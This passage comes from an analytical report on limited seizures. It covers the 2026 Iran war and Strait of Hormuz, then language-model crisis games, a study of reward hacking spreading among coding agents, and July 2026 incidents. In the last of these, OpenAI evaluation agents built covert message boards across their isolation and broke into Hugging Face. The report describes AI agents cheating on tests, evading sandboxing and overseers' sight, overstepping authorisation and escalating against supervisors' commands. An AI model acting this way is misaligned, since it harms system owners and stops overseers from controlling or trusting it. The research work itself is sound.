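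The 2026 attack on Iran was too ambitious to be a limited fait accompli and was closer to brute force. According to *A security dilemma made worse* (Kelanic 2026), President Donald Trump hoped the government would fall, and his administration apparently expected Iran's surviving leaders to capitulate or a popular uprising to replace them. The case is a useful test of how a defender behaves when accepting its losses could mean losing everything.

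### The limited strikes of June 2025

On 22 June 2025, after Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days, American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump declared the mission a success and called for peace. The strikes resembled a fait accompli because Iran could not undo the damage and had to decide whether to start a wider war over it. They were not one in the strict sense, since American forces seized nothing.

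Iran gave notice through intermediaries before it fired 14 missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar on 23 June. Nobody died, Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire began the next day. Ships kept sailing through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, although Iran's parliament had endorsed closing it. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, stayed out of the war. *Iran's War Strategy*, a March 2026 commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, described Iran's clashes with Israel and the United States in 2024 and 2025 as short, limited exchanges with a choreographed end.

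The effects of the American strikes lasted. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by up to two years. According to Kelanic, the American director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had neither rebuilt the sites nor resumed enriching uranium. But Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so other governments now know much less about its uranium stockpile.

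Restraint did not protect Iran for long. A Stimson Center analysis from March 2026 argued that repeated attacks since 2024 had taught Tehran that restraint does not deter an opponent who shows none. But Washington may have concluded that Iran would not widen a war even after losing its main nuclear sites. If so, it overlooked Iran's signal before the 2026 attack that it would not respond as it had in 2025.

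### Why Iran widened the war in 2026

On 28 February 2026, while nuclear negotiations were under way, the opening strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and several other senior officials. Within 24 hours Iran hit nine countries: Israel, five Gulf states, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. By 5 March it had drawn in 14, including Cyprus and Azerbaijan, and Hezbollah had joined the war. Iran also escalated vertically, striking hotels and airports in the Gulf as well as American bases on the first day, and energy installations in Saudi Arabia and Qatar a day later.

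The higher stakes could explain much of the change. In the earlier worked example, widening the conflict with a 20% chance of success was worth −1 to a defender with 15 at stake, before counting the danger of general war. If the defender instead expects to lose 80 by giving way, the same attempt is worth +12 (0.2 × 80 − 4), and the defender would accept up to a 12% risk of a general war in which it would lose 100. Iran's leaders had even less reason for caution than this example suggests, because they were already under heavy attack and widening the war could add less to their losses.

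In 2025 Trump presented the American strikes as finished, which gave Iran a way to end the exchange. In 2026 he expressed hope that the government would fall, so Iran's leaders could not expect restraint to stop the bombing. They had also seen a mild reply fail to prevent another attack. Comparing the two years therefore cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of these other changes.

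### Pressure through neighbours and oil

Iran could not defeat American forces directly. Its defence budget in 2024 was about $8 billion, against $968 billion for the United States. But it could find suitable targets more easily than the American planners of 1980, who faced a problem described by Joshua Epstein: the most valuable targets were also the most dangerous to attack. The oil and gas installations across the Gulf mattered to the whole world economy, and they belonged to governments that had urged Washington not to start the war.

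According to figures cited by the Stimson Center, Iran launched more than 750 missiles and 2,000 drones across the region in roughly the first ten days, and aimed only about 180 of them at Israel. The United Arab Emirates alone faced over 1,400 drones and 260 ballistic missiles. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later told journalists, "We are bombing our neighbors to pressure America into stopping its strikes on us," as quoted in The Soufan Center's *The U.S.-Iran War Escalates and Expands Horizontally* (2026).

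Gulf governments could exert that pressure because American forces used their bases and airspace. In early May the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to guide ships through Hormuz, and abandoned it after barely two days. Kelanic attributed the decision to an Iranian barrage that led Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to deny the United States use of their airspace and bases. In late July Iran threatened the region's desalination plants, which supply 90% of Kuwait's water. Gulf leaders then persuaded Trump to drop a planned major strike, according to The Soufan Center's *Widening War Carries Risks for Tehran as Well as Washington* (2026).

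Iran could use oil to put pressure on American voters. About 20 million barrels a day, a fifth of the world's supply, normally left the Gulf through Hormuz. Iran hit at least 22 merchant ships in the first phase of the war, and most owners then refused to risk their crews and vessels, so Iran did not need to sink many tankers to stop the traffic. Gulf producers had to cut output by as much as 14.4 million barrels a day, the largest supply shock in the history of the oil market. Oil passed $110 a barrel within the first ten days or so, and European gas futures rose 76% in a week.

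The wider war also used up American weapons. In its first four days, American and allied forces fired more Patriot interceptors than Ukraine had received in four years. By late July, Iranian attacks had killed at least 18 American service members and wounded over 600.

But the Gulf states did not expel American forces, as Iran most wanted, and some began to fight back. The Emirates reportedly struck Iranian targets for several months. In July Bahrain and Kuwait joined them in a bombing raid on military targets inside Iran, the first known direct attack on Iran by either country. At the end of that month Saudi Arabia joined an American strike on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The Saudis avoided Iranian territory and said they did not seek escalation.

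The Stimson Center considered the objection that Iranian attacks on the Gulf states would push them towards Washington. It expected their fear of a longer war to outweigh their anger, because Iran's government was fighting for survival and theirs were not. Gulf leaders showed both reactions. They restrained particular American operations but kept the alliance and, in some cases, bombed Iran themselves.

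### Hormuz as a seizure of its own

The roles are reversed in the strait, where Iran is the challenger and the United States is the main defender of free passage. Iran declared the strait closed to "hostile" shipping when the war began, and now requires ships to get a permit from its Persian Gulf Strait Authority. Some ships have reportedly paid about $2 million for safe passage.

Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz, a shared route, without its users' consent, betting that they would accept the change rather than suffer the losses of reopening the strait by force. The case only partly fits the idea of a limited fait accompli, because Iran acted in reprisal during a large war and its gain was not small. But like the blockade in Schelling's example, Iran's control leaves the next move to each approaching ship, which has to face missiles, drones and mines near the coast.

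Bombing did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran's government still had to decide to let ships through. By mid-March, American and Israeli forces had carried out over 15,000 strikes in 26 of Iran's 31 provinces, according to *The End of Managed Escalation in the Gulf* (Mason and Jalkebro, 2026). When Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, after 40 days of fighting, control of the strait was still in dispute. Mason and Jalkebro concluded, much as Schelling had, that "Destruction is not coercion".

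The United States then tried economic pressure, beginning a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. Daniel Byman called this "blockading the blockaders" in CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power*. The blockade gave Washington something to trade that was closely connected to the dispute. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum under which Iran would reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks. In return, the United States would lift the blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and release frozen assets.

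The exchange lasted about three weeks. Iran insisted that ships would not regain the free passage they had before the war, according to Al-Monitor's *US strikes Iran after Hormuz attacks, Tehran threatens response* (2026). In early July, after attacks on three commercial ships, the United States bombed Iran again and restored sanctions. It resumed the blockade on 13 July. American aircraft then began hitting bridges and roads between the coast and the rest of Iran. Iran widened the war further, killing two American service members in a barrage on Jordan, and its Houthi allies in Yemen began attacking Saudi shipping in the Red Sea.

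### The accord of August 2026

By early August, Iran and Oman seemed close to an agreement that Trump said might be announced within days. Under the terms described by the Soufan Center, Iran would manage ships entering the Gulf for 60 days and Oman would manage those leaving, in "coordination" with Iran. Neither would charge tolls, though they might share voluntary service fees. The fighting would stop and the United States would lift its blockade while Iran and Oman negotiated a permanent arrangement.

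An agreement on those terms would have let Iran keep much of what it had gained, because ships would have passed under a system that Iran helped to run. Washington seemed ready to accept this. Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that the administration hoped Tehran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme.

The accord did not reopen the strait. The June memorandum expired on 17 August. Eight days later Iran and Oman announced a framework for a temporary corridor and joint mine clearance, but had not agreed on the conditions for reopening. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, demanded an end to the war on all fronts, the lifting of the blockade and a settlement in Yemen, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran-Oman talks on opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Washington rejected Iran's plan to share fees with Oman.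 Trump had threatened to bomb Oman if it "gets in the way", according to Siasat's *Iran, Oman discuss managing traffic through Strait of Hormuz*.

The Omani researcher Abdallah Baaboud blamed the delay on a difference in strategy. Oman wanted to separate navigation from the rest of the war, while Iran wanted to use the strait to settle larger disputes over sanctions, compensation and security guarantees. Those demands were only loosely connected to shipping, which made it harder for Iran to turn its leverage into concessions.

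KSL's *Iran and US hit tankers in biggest wave of attacks on shipping* reported that the United States sank five Iranian tankers in September and that Iran said it had attacked ten ships in reply. Mediafax's *Iranul ordonă înăsprirea blocadei din Strâmtoarea Ormuz și amenință SUA cu atacuri* (2026) reported that by late November Iran had seven conditions for reopening Hormuz, and that its army chief said Iran would close the strait further each day until the United States met them.

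### How much control Iran still has

The most effective American response has been a local one, with the navy escorting commercial ships out of the Gulf since July, mostly along the Omani coast. Many tankers cross with their tracking systems off and transfer their oil to larger ships outside the strait, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). PortNews' *Suezmax and Aframax tankers ship over 2m barrels a day through Hormuz* reported that 11.4 million barrels a day were passing through Hormuz by October, the most since the war began. That is somewhat more than half the pre-war flow.

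Total Gulf exports have recovered further, partly because pipelines carry some Saudi and Emirati oil around the strait. They averaged 18.4 million barrels a day in the first 25 days of November, or 83% of the pre-war level, according to preliminary data in Ghaddar and Adomaitis's *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*. But the shipping journal Lloyd's List found that crude loadings had fallen 28% from their October peak, according to OilReview's *Завантаження нафти в Перській затоці скоротилося на 28% у листопаді* (2026). Tankers now hide their movements, so analysts may revise both figures.

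Iran has responded by attacking the escorted route. Attackers hit 14 commercial ships in September, 37 in October and 33 in November, according to Kommersant's *Экспорт нефти из стран Персидского залива в ноябре достиг 80%* (2026). The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, has confirmed at least 147 incidents and 26 deaths in and around the strait since February.

In the second half of November, Iran struck at least 15 ships leaving under American protection, as Swan, Schmitt and Bergman reported in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. American aircraft were bombing missile and air defence sites along the strait almost every other day, but officials told the reporters that this had not slowed the attacks. The fighting was at its most intense since the summer.

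American escalation has therefore not undone Iran's seizure, though escorts and new routes have made it much less valuable. Iran can no longer keep most Gulf oil from reaching the market, but it can still make every unapproved voyage dangerous, and it has not stopped doing so despite the bombing and the blockade. It is not yet clear whether the seizure will hold, because the war had not ended by early December 2026. Diplomacy had almost stopped, and Trump had said that attacks on Iran might resume after the New Year.

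### The dispute over whether widening works

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is among those who see widening a conflict as an effective strategy for the weaker side. His *Bombing to Win* (1996) argued that bombing civilians to punish a country rarely makes its government give way, whereas defeating its military strategy can. Iran's attacks on Gulf cities and shipping were also mostly punishment, but they had a better chance of working because the governments and voters under pressure had much less at stake than Iran's leaders did.

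Takeyh (2026), in *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War?*, likewise expected that the side that sees a war as a fight for survival would endure more than a distant power that chose to start it. Byman thought Iranian leaders had some reason to believe they could outlast the United States. Swan and his colleagues reported an Israeli intelligence finding that many of these leaders think they now have the upper hand. They took Republican losses in the November congressional elections as a sign that the American public would not support another long campaign.

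The Soufan Center put more weight on the harm to Iran. Widening the war made Iran more enemies and did not deter Trump from renewing the strikes in July. The blockade has removed roughly 2 million barrels a day of Iranian exports from the market, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026). Iran's currency has fallen to a record low of more than 3 million rials to the dollar. Even so, American officials see no sign that Iran's leaders intend to give in.

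Kelanic took a middle position, arguing that no military solution could end Iran's leverage over Hormuz but that the leverage was a "wasting asset" that would weaken with use as buyers and shippers adapted. Oil prices since then give this some support. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose above $110 a barrel in October but closed at $92.94 on 3 December, despite near-record attacks on ships. However, some of that adaptation is temporary. The United States has drawn its strategic oil reserve down to its lowest level since 1982, according to The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026), so it has less to release if the flow stops again.

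Much of the disagreement arises because people judge the strategy by different aims. Iran's government survived, and in June it briefly won sanctions relief it had lacked before the war. Widening the war probably helped with both, although Iran's buried missile sites and its leaders' firm hold on the country also made a quick American victory unlikely. Widening the war failed within months as a way of preventing further attacks, and it has not secured terms that would let Iran rebuild its economy.

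### The American seizures of January 2026

Two American operations earlier in the year fit the definition of a limited fait accompli much better. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump threatened a second, larger attack if necessary. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, denounced the raid and then began to cooperate with Washington, including over oil.

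Venezuela had almost no way to widen the conflict. It produced about 1% of the world's oil and controlled no route that other exporters needed, and its forces could not threaten American bases the way Iran's could. Its partners, Russia and China, condemned the raid but did not fight over it.

The surviving government also had less reason to take such a risk. The United States had removed one man and left most other officials in their posts, so they could keep their power by accepting the loss. The lack of means and the lower stakes both favoured acceptance, and it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more. In Iran, by contrast, those who killed the leader also hoped to overthrow everyone beneath him.

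On 7 January American forces boarded the tanker *Marinera*, formerly the *Bella 1*, in the North Atlantic after pursuing it for weeks from the Caribbean. The ship was under American sanctions and had switched to a Russian flag during the chase. Russia had reportedly sent naval vessels to escort it. Russia protested against the seizure and asked for the return of its citizens among the crew, but did not retaliate against American ships.

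Russia, unlike Venezuela, could have widened that dispute in many ways, from harassing merchant ships to sabotage in Europe. It seems not to have wanted to. One ageing tanker was worth little, and Moscow wanted Trump's goodwill in negotiations over Ukraine.

The raid on Caracas may have influenced the decision to attack Iran. Takeyh thought Maduro's capture and the anti-government uprising in Iran that month convinced Trump he could win easily in the Middle East. He called this a misreading of Iran, whose government had deeper roots in its society than Venezuela's. The raid was also a poor guide to how Iran was likely to respond, since Venezuela had no equivalent of the Strait of Hormuz.

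## Experiments with language models in crises and shared tasks

Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, so researchers could use them to compare defenders who can widen a conflict with defenders who cannot, a comparison that human war games lack. No published study seems to have done this. The existing crisis games measure how far models escalate, and most do not let a player take something small and then wait for a response. Experiments in which agents share a task provide more evidence on a narrower question, whether accepting one unauthorised act leads to more of them.

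### Models as heads of state

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, all escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare except from a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

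One scenario began just after one nation had invaded another, the closest the experiment came to a fait accompli. The invasion did not reliably make the models more violent. For GPT-3.5, violent acts made up 2% of actions in a neutral scenario and about 0.6% after the invasion. But players could aim an action only at a country, not at a place within it, so the results don't show whether an attack was an attempt to retake the lost ground or was aimed somewhere else.

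Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to those choices. This is a serious weakness for studying faits accomplis, because a challenger bets on how much a particular defender cares about the loss.

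Newer models differ more from one another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each leading a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, each leader forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

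At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices. Payne had no human players for comparison.

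Payne called the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game discouraged them. A side that chose a milder option than its opponent lost ground, and in one scenario leaders were warned that they would lose their allies if they backed down.

A defender can also accept a loss without conceding anything, and GPT-5.2 repeatedly came close to this. In games without a deadline, it lost all four contests against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. When it played a copy of itself, one side slowly lost a little ground over 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use.

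In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 always used nuclear weapons, and it won six of the eight. Its restraint in games without a deadline seems to have depended on having another turn in which to recover. If defenders reason this way, a challenger does better when the defender's loss looks small and reversible than when it looks final. However, the deadline games also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the government or a mineral concession that went entirely to the winner. Payne acknowledged that the design could not fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

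The games also offer some evidence on promises to stop. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. A challenger that behaved like this could win trust with small, honest moves and then take more than it had said it would. GPT-5.2's opponents correctly believed that it would hold back and pressed it harder.

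Payne's game does not test whether a limited seizure holds. Both sides moved at once, so neither could seize something, stop, and leave the other to decide how to respond. The game also had only one territorial score. It ranked actions on one scale, with sanctions below a border attack and a strike deep inside the opponent's country above it, and the gap between the two sides' choices decided who gained ground. A defender therefore could not lose locally while building up leverage elsewhere.

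*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions rather than whole games. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% to 23% across models, but every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

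Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in nearly two-thirds of its games for Payne and hardly ever recommended using them in the benchmark. Part of the gap comes from counting by game, since a single use in up to 40 turns is enough for a game to count. Payne's rules also rewarded escalation, while the benchmark had no winner.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and their answer options specify how much force to use but not where. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single game between two models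 is therefore weak evidence of how either would usually respond to a seizure.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 five-round games about Greenland, with eight possible actions. This game is closer to the situation this report examines because the players contest a single territory, the challenger is much stronger than the defender, and other parties can join in. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its normal level.

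Only three of the eight models ever brought about a peaceful American acquisition. This game does not test a fait accompli either, because a peaceful acquisition is more like a purchase than a seizure, and the players again moved simultaneously.

The theory behind the Greenland game helps explain why allies may fail to widen a dispute. Adl and Williams assume that the allies who resist share the burden of resisting. If that burden is 12, the first ally to act bears all of it, but a fourth would bear only 3. Each ally may therefore wait for the others, so a challenger may face no wider response even if every ally wants one.

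In most of these games a model represents a government, but the models in Xu and colleagues (2025) were more like agents acting without permission. The study tested 12 models in simulations and found that models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### When a team accepts one agent's cheat

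When an AI agent acts unilaterally in ordinary work, it usually acts without the consent of the person who sets the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens after one agent breaks a rule and an automated check lets the result through. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass such a check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly based on one OpenAI model, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance.

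Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but in the main experiments one test could be passed only by giving a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that test. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each piece had passed the tests.

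When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. With GPT-4.1, an older model, cheating rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in the record to 86% with one and 94% with three.

These results resemble Schelling's point about interdependent commitments, except that other agents learn the lesson as well as the one that broke the rule. The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had not. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

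Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop agents from copying it, and most did so even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

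Vaid offered two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works. Both seem to matter. When Vaid told lone agents that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without an example, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. But permission cannot explain why so many agents copied a rejected cheat. A defender faces the same difficulty after a seizure, because its reply can change what others expect to get away with, but they will still know how the challenger did it.

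Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When a teammate warned agents in the chat, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. Admitting in a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for the model that Vaid used most.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one persistent cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they gave warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

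Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid noted that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Vaid's results support the claim that tolerating one unilateral act invites more, but the comparison with states has limits. The automated check passed the cheat because it could not detect it, whereas a defender that accepts a seizure knows what it has lost. The agents also had nothing at stake outside the task, so the experiments do not show whether the threat of losing something elsewhere would have stopped the first cheat or the later ones.

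### Punishment and retaliation among agents

Repeated games can show whether agents respond to a threat of punishment. In a public-goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, and some versions let them spend tokens to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people who had played such a game. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

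The models' choice of targets may explain why punishment failed. They tended to punish the players who had contributed more, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. They also hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12. A program converted the models' written answers into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

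Payne described much more retaliation in an earlier tournament, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents.

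The rules of the games may explain the difference as much as the models do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate by ceasing to cooperate, which also protects it from further losses. In the public-goods game, a player has to pay to punish and gets no direct return. That is closer to the position of a defender considering a reprisal that would hurt the challenger without recovering the territory.

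Other experiments let agents overuse a common resource. In GovSim, a simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failed because they could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. That paper introduced a version in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool. Taking everything is far more drastic than a limited fait accompli, and because the rules allow it, this version does not test how agents respond to an unauthorised act.

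In all of these games, an injured player can respond only within the game in which it lost. A direct test would give the same agents two shared resources and let one agent take too much from the first. Only some groups would be able to cut that agent off from the second. If agents took less in those groups, that would be evidence that the ability to widen a dispute can deter them. Researchers could also check whether agents that took too much gave any of it back.

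### Wording, suspicion of a test, and real tools

Small changes to a prompt can alter results like these. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, and in 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that difference may reflect training data about each country's actual policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for one model, but had no significant effect on five of the eight. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

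Running more games and giving models fuller briefings may not make them behave more like real governments. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether groups of simulated people reproduce effects that researchers have found in real ones. Success depended on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the size of the group or the amount of background information. The models could also predict human behaviour that their simulations failed to reproduce. A model could therefore be better at forecasting how a government would respond to a seizure than at playing that government in a game.

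Models may also behave differently if a scenario looks to them like a test. A model that identifies a crisis as a game may play to win, as human players in a war game might, or it may show more restraint than usual if it identifies the crisis as a check on its conduct. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but they named the nations after colours, which may have revealed that the scenario was fictional.

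One way to measure this effect is to tell only some of the agents that they are playing a game. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which agents could kill one another for energy, included a version in which they were told they were players in a simulation game. Such a comparison shows how telling agents this changes their behavior, but not what they suspect when they aren't told.

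Vaid's experiments are closer to real conduct than the crisis games. In the crisis games, a model orders a nuclear strike by choosing from a menu, often while playing a leader whom the prompt describes as bold or unpredictable. Its choice may reflect how it thinks such a leader would act more than what it would do with its own access to a company's systems. Vaid's agents opened files, ran tests and submitted working code without playing a character, and the rule they broke applied to them directly. However, each agent worked in a private copy of the task, where cheating could not damage anything other people relied on.

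## Narrow unilateral actions by AI agents: incidents and the limits of the comparison

In July 2026, AI agents acted without permission on other people's systems. Agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Later that month, an Anthropic model tried to get harmful code into a public software project during a test of the model by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

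Investigators treated both incidents as failures of security and training. The comparison below between the agents and states that seize territory is an inference that goes beyond their findings.

### How the parts correspond

| Between states | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Challenger | The agent, or group of agents, that acts without consent |
| Defender | Whoever owns the thing affected, or whoever set the task |
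| Limited gain | A changed file, a payment, a claim on a shared resource, a message to an outsider |
| Accepting | Leaving the change in place |
| Local reversal | Restoring the file, recovering the money, releasing the resource, retracting the message |
| Widening | Withdrawing the agent's access, stopping all its copies, retraining the model, suing, regulating |
| Holding | The change is still there when people have finished dealing with the incident |

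The comparison fits best when the act is small and the agent completes it before anyone can object. If an agent deletes a colleague's draft to free up disk space, the colleague is in roughly the same position as a government that has lost an islet. Vertical escalation is harder to fit into the comparison, because ending a run is about the most severe thing an operator can do to a single agent, and operators do it routinely.

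The injured party often does not control the agent. Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them running. An injured party without that control may have to go to court. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 for using agents disguised as human users to visit Amazon's online store. By Amazon's account, Perplexity sent the agents itself, which would make Perplexity the challenger, whereas in the July incidents the agents did things their operators had not asked for.

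### Undoing one act or withdrawing access

Suppose a coding agent makes a change that nobody approved, and the owner would lose 4 hours of work by living with it. The owner also expects to lose 20 more hours to similar changes later. Undoing the change takes 1 hour, which leaves the owner 3 hours better off than accepting it. If the owner withdraws the agent's access, they lose 15 hours, including the hour of repair and the useful work the agent would have done. They avoid all 24 hours of damage, so they end up 9 hours better off than if they had accepted the change.

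If the owner expects only 10 hours of repeats, withdrawal avoids 14 hours of damage but loses 15, for a net value of −1, so the owner should just undo the change. The next table adds variations. All the numbers are invented, and each result is in hours compared with accepting the change.

| Situation | Undo the change | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of expected repeats | +3 | +9 |
| 10 hours of expected repeats | +3 | −1 |
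| 20 hours of repeats, and the change costs 8 hours instead of 4 | +7 | +13 |
| 20 hours of repeats, and nobody can undo the change | Not possible | +6 |
| 20 hours of repeats, and withdrawal costs other users 15 hours | +3 | −6 |

In this example, withdrawal is better than undoing the change whenever the owner expects more than 14 hours of damage from repeats. The size of the original loss doesn't affect this choice directly, because both replies recover it. It does affect whether the owner should reply at all, since an hour of repair isn't worthwhile for ten minutes of damage. A serious act may also lead the owner to expect worse repeats, which would favor withdrawal.

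In Maass's acceptance condition, a defender stops fearing further losses only if its retaliation reverses the seizure. But an owner who withdraws an AI agent's access prevents that agent from repeating the act, even when nobody can undo the first one. This makes the wide reply much more useful against an agent than against a state.

The owner may also be able to remove just one permission. If that took 3 hours in total, including the repair, and prevented half of the repeats, it would be worth 4 + 10 − 3, or +11, which is better than withdrawing access altogether.

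### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the attack to a much smaller unauthorised act. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

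OpenAI had already removed one message board that agents had built in the package store. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused the store to fail, and OpenAI paused several evaluations while it investigated. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built another board. OpenAI had fixed the flaw that gave agents administrator access, but new agents could still leave messages.

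About 1,200 agents used the new board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been working on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR had AI models classify why 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour had done so. The models classified 97 as seeking access to the program that scored the test or information about it. METR did not check those classifications in detail.

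The agents did not need any of this to pass. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They held back because they believed a scorer would read the transcripts of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Most of the leading agents had stopped by then, because a large group of runs ended together early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. The agents did not keep their access, although revoking stolen credentials does not take back information already copied.

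#### How widely people replied

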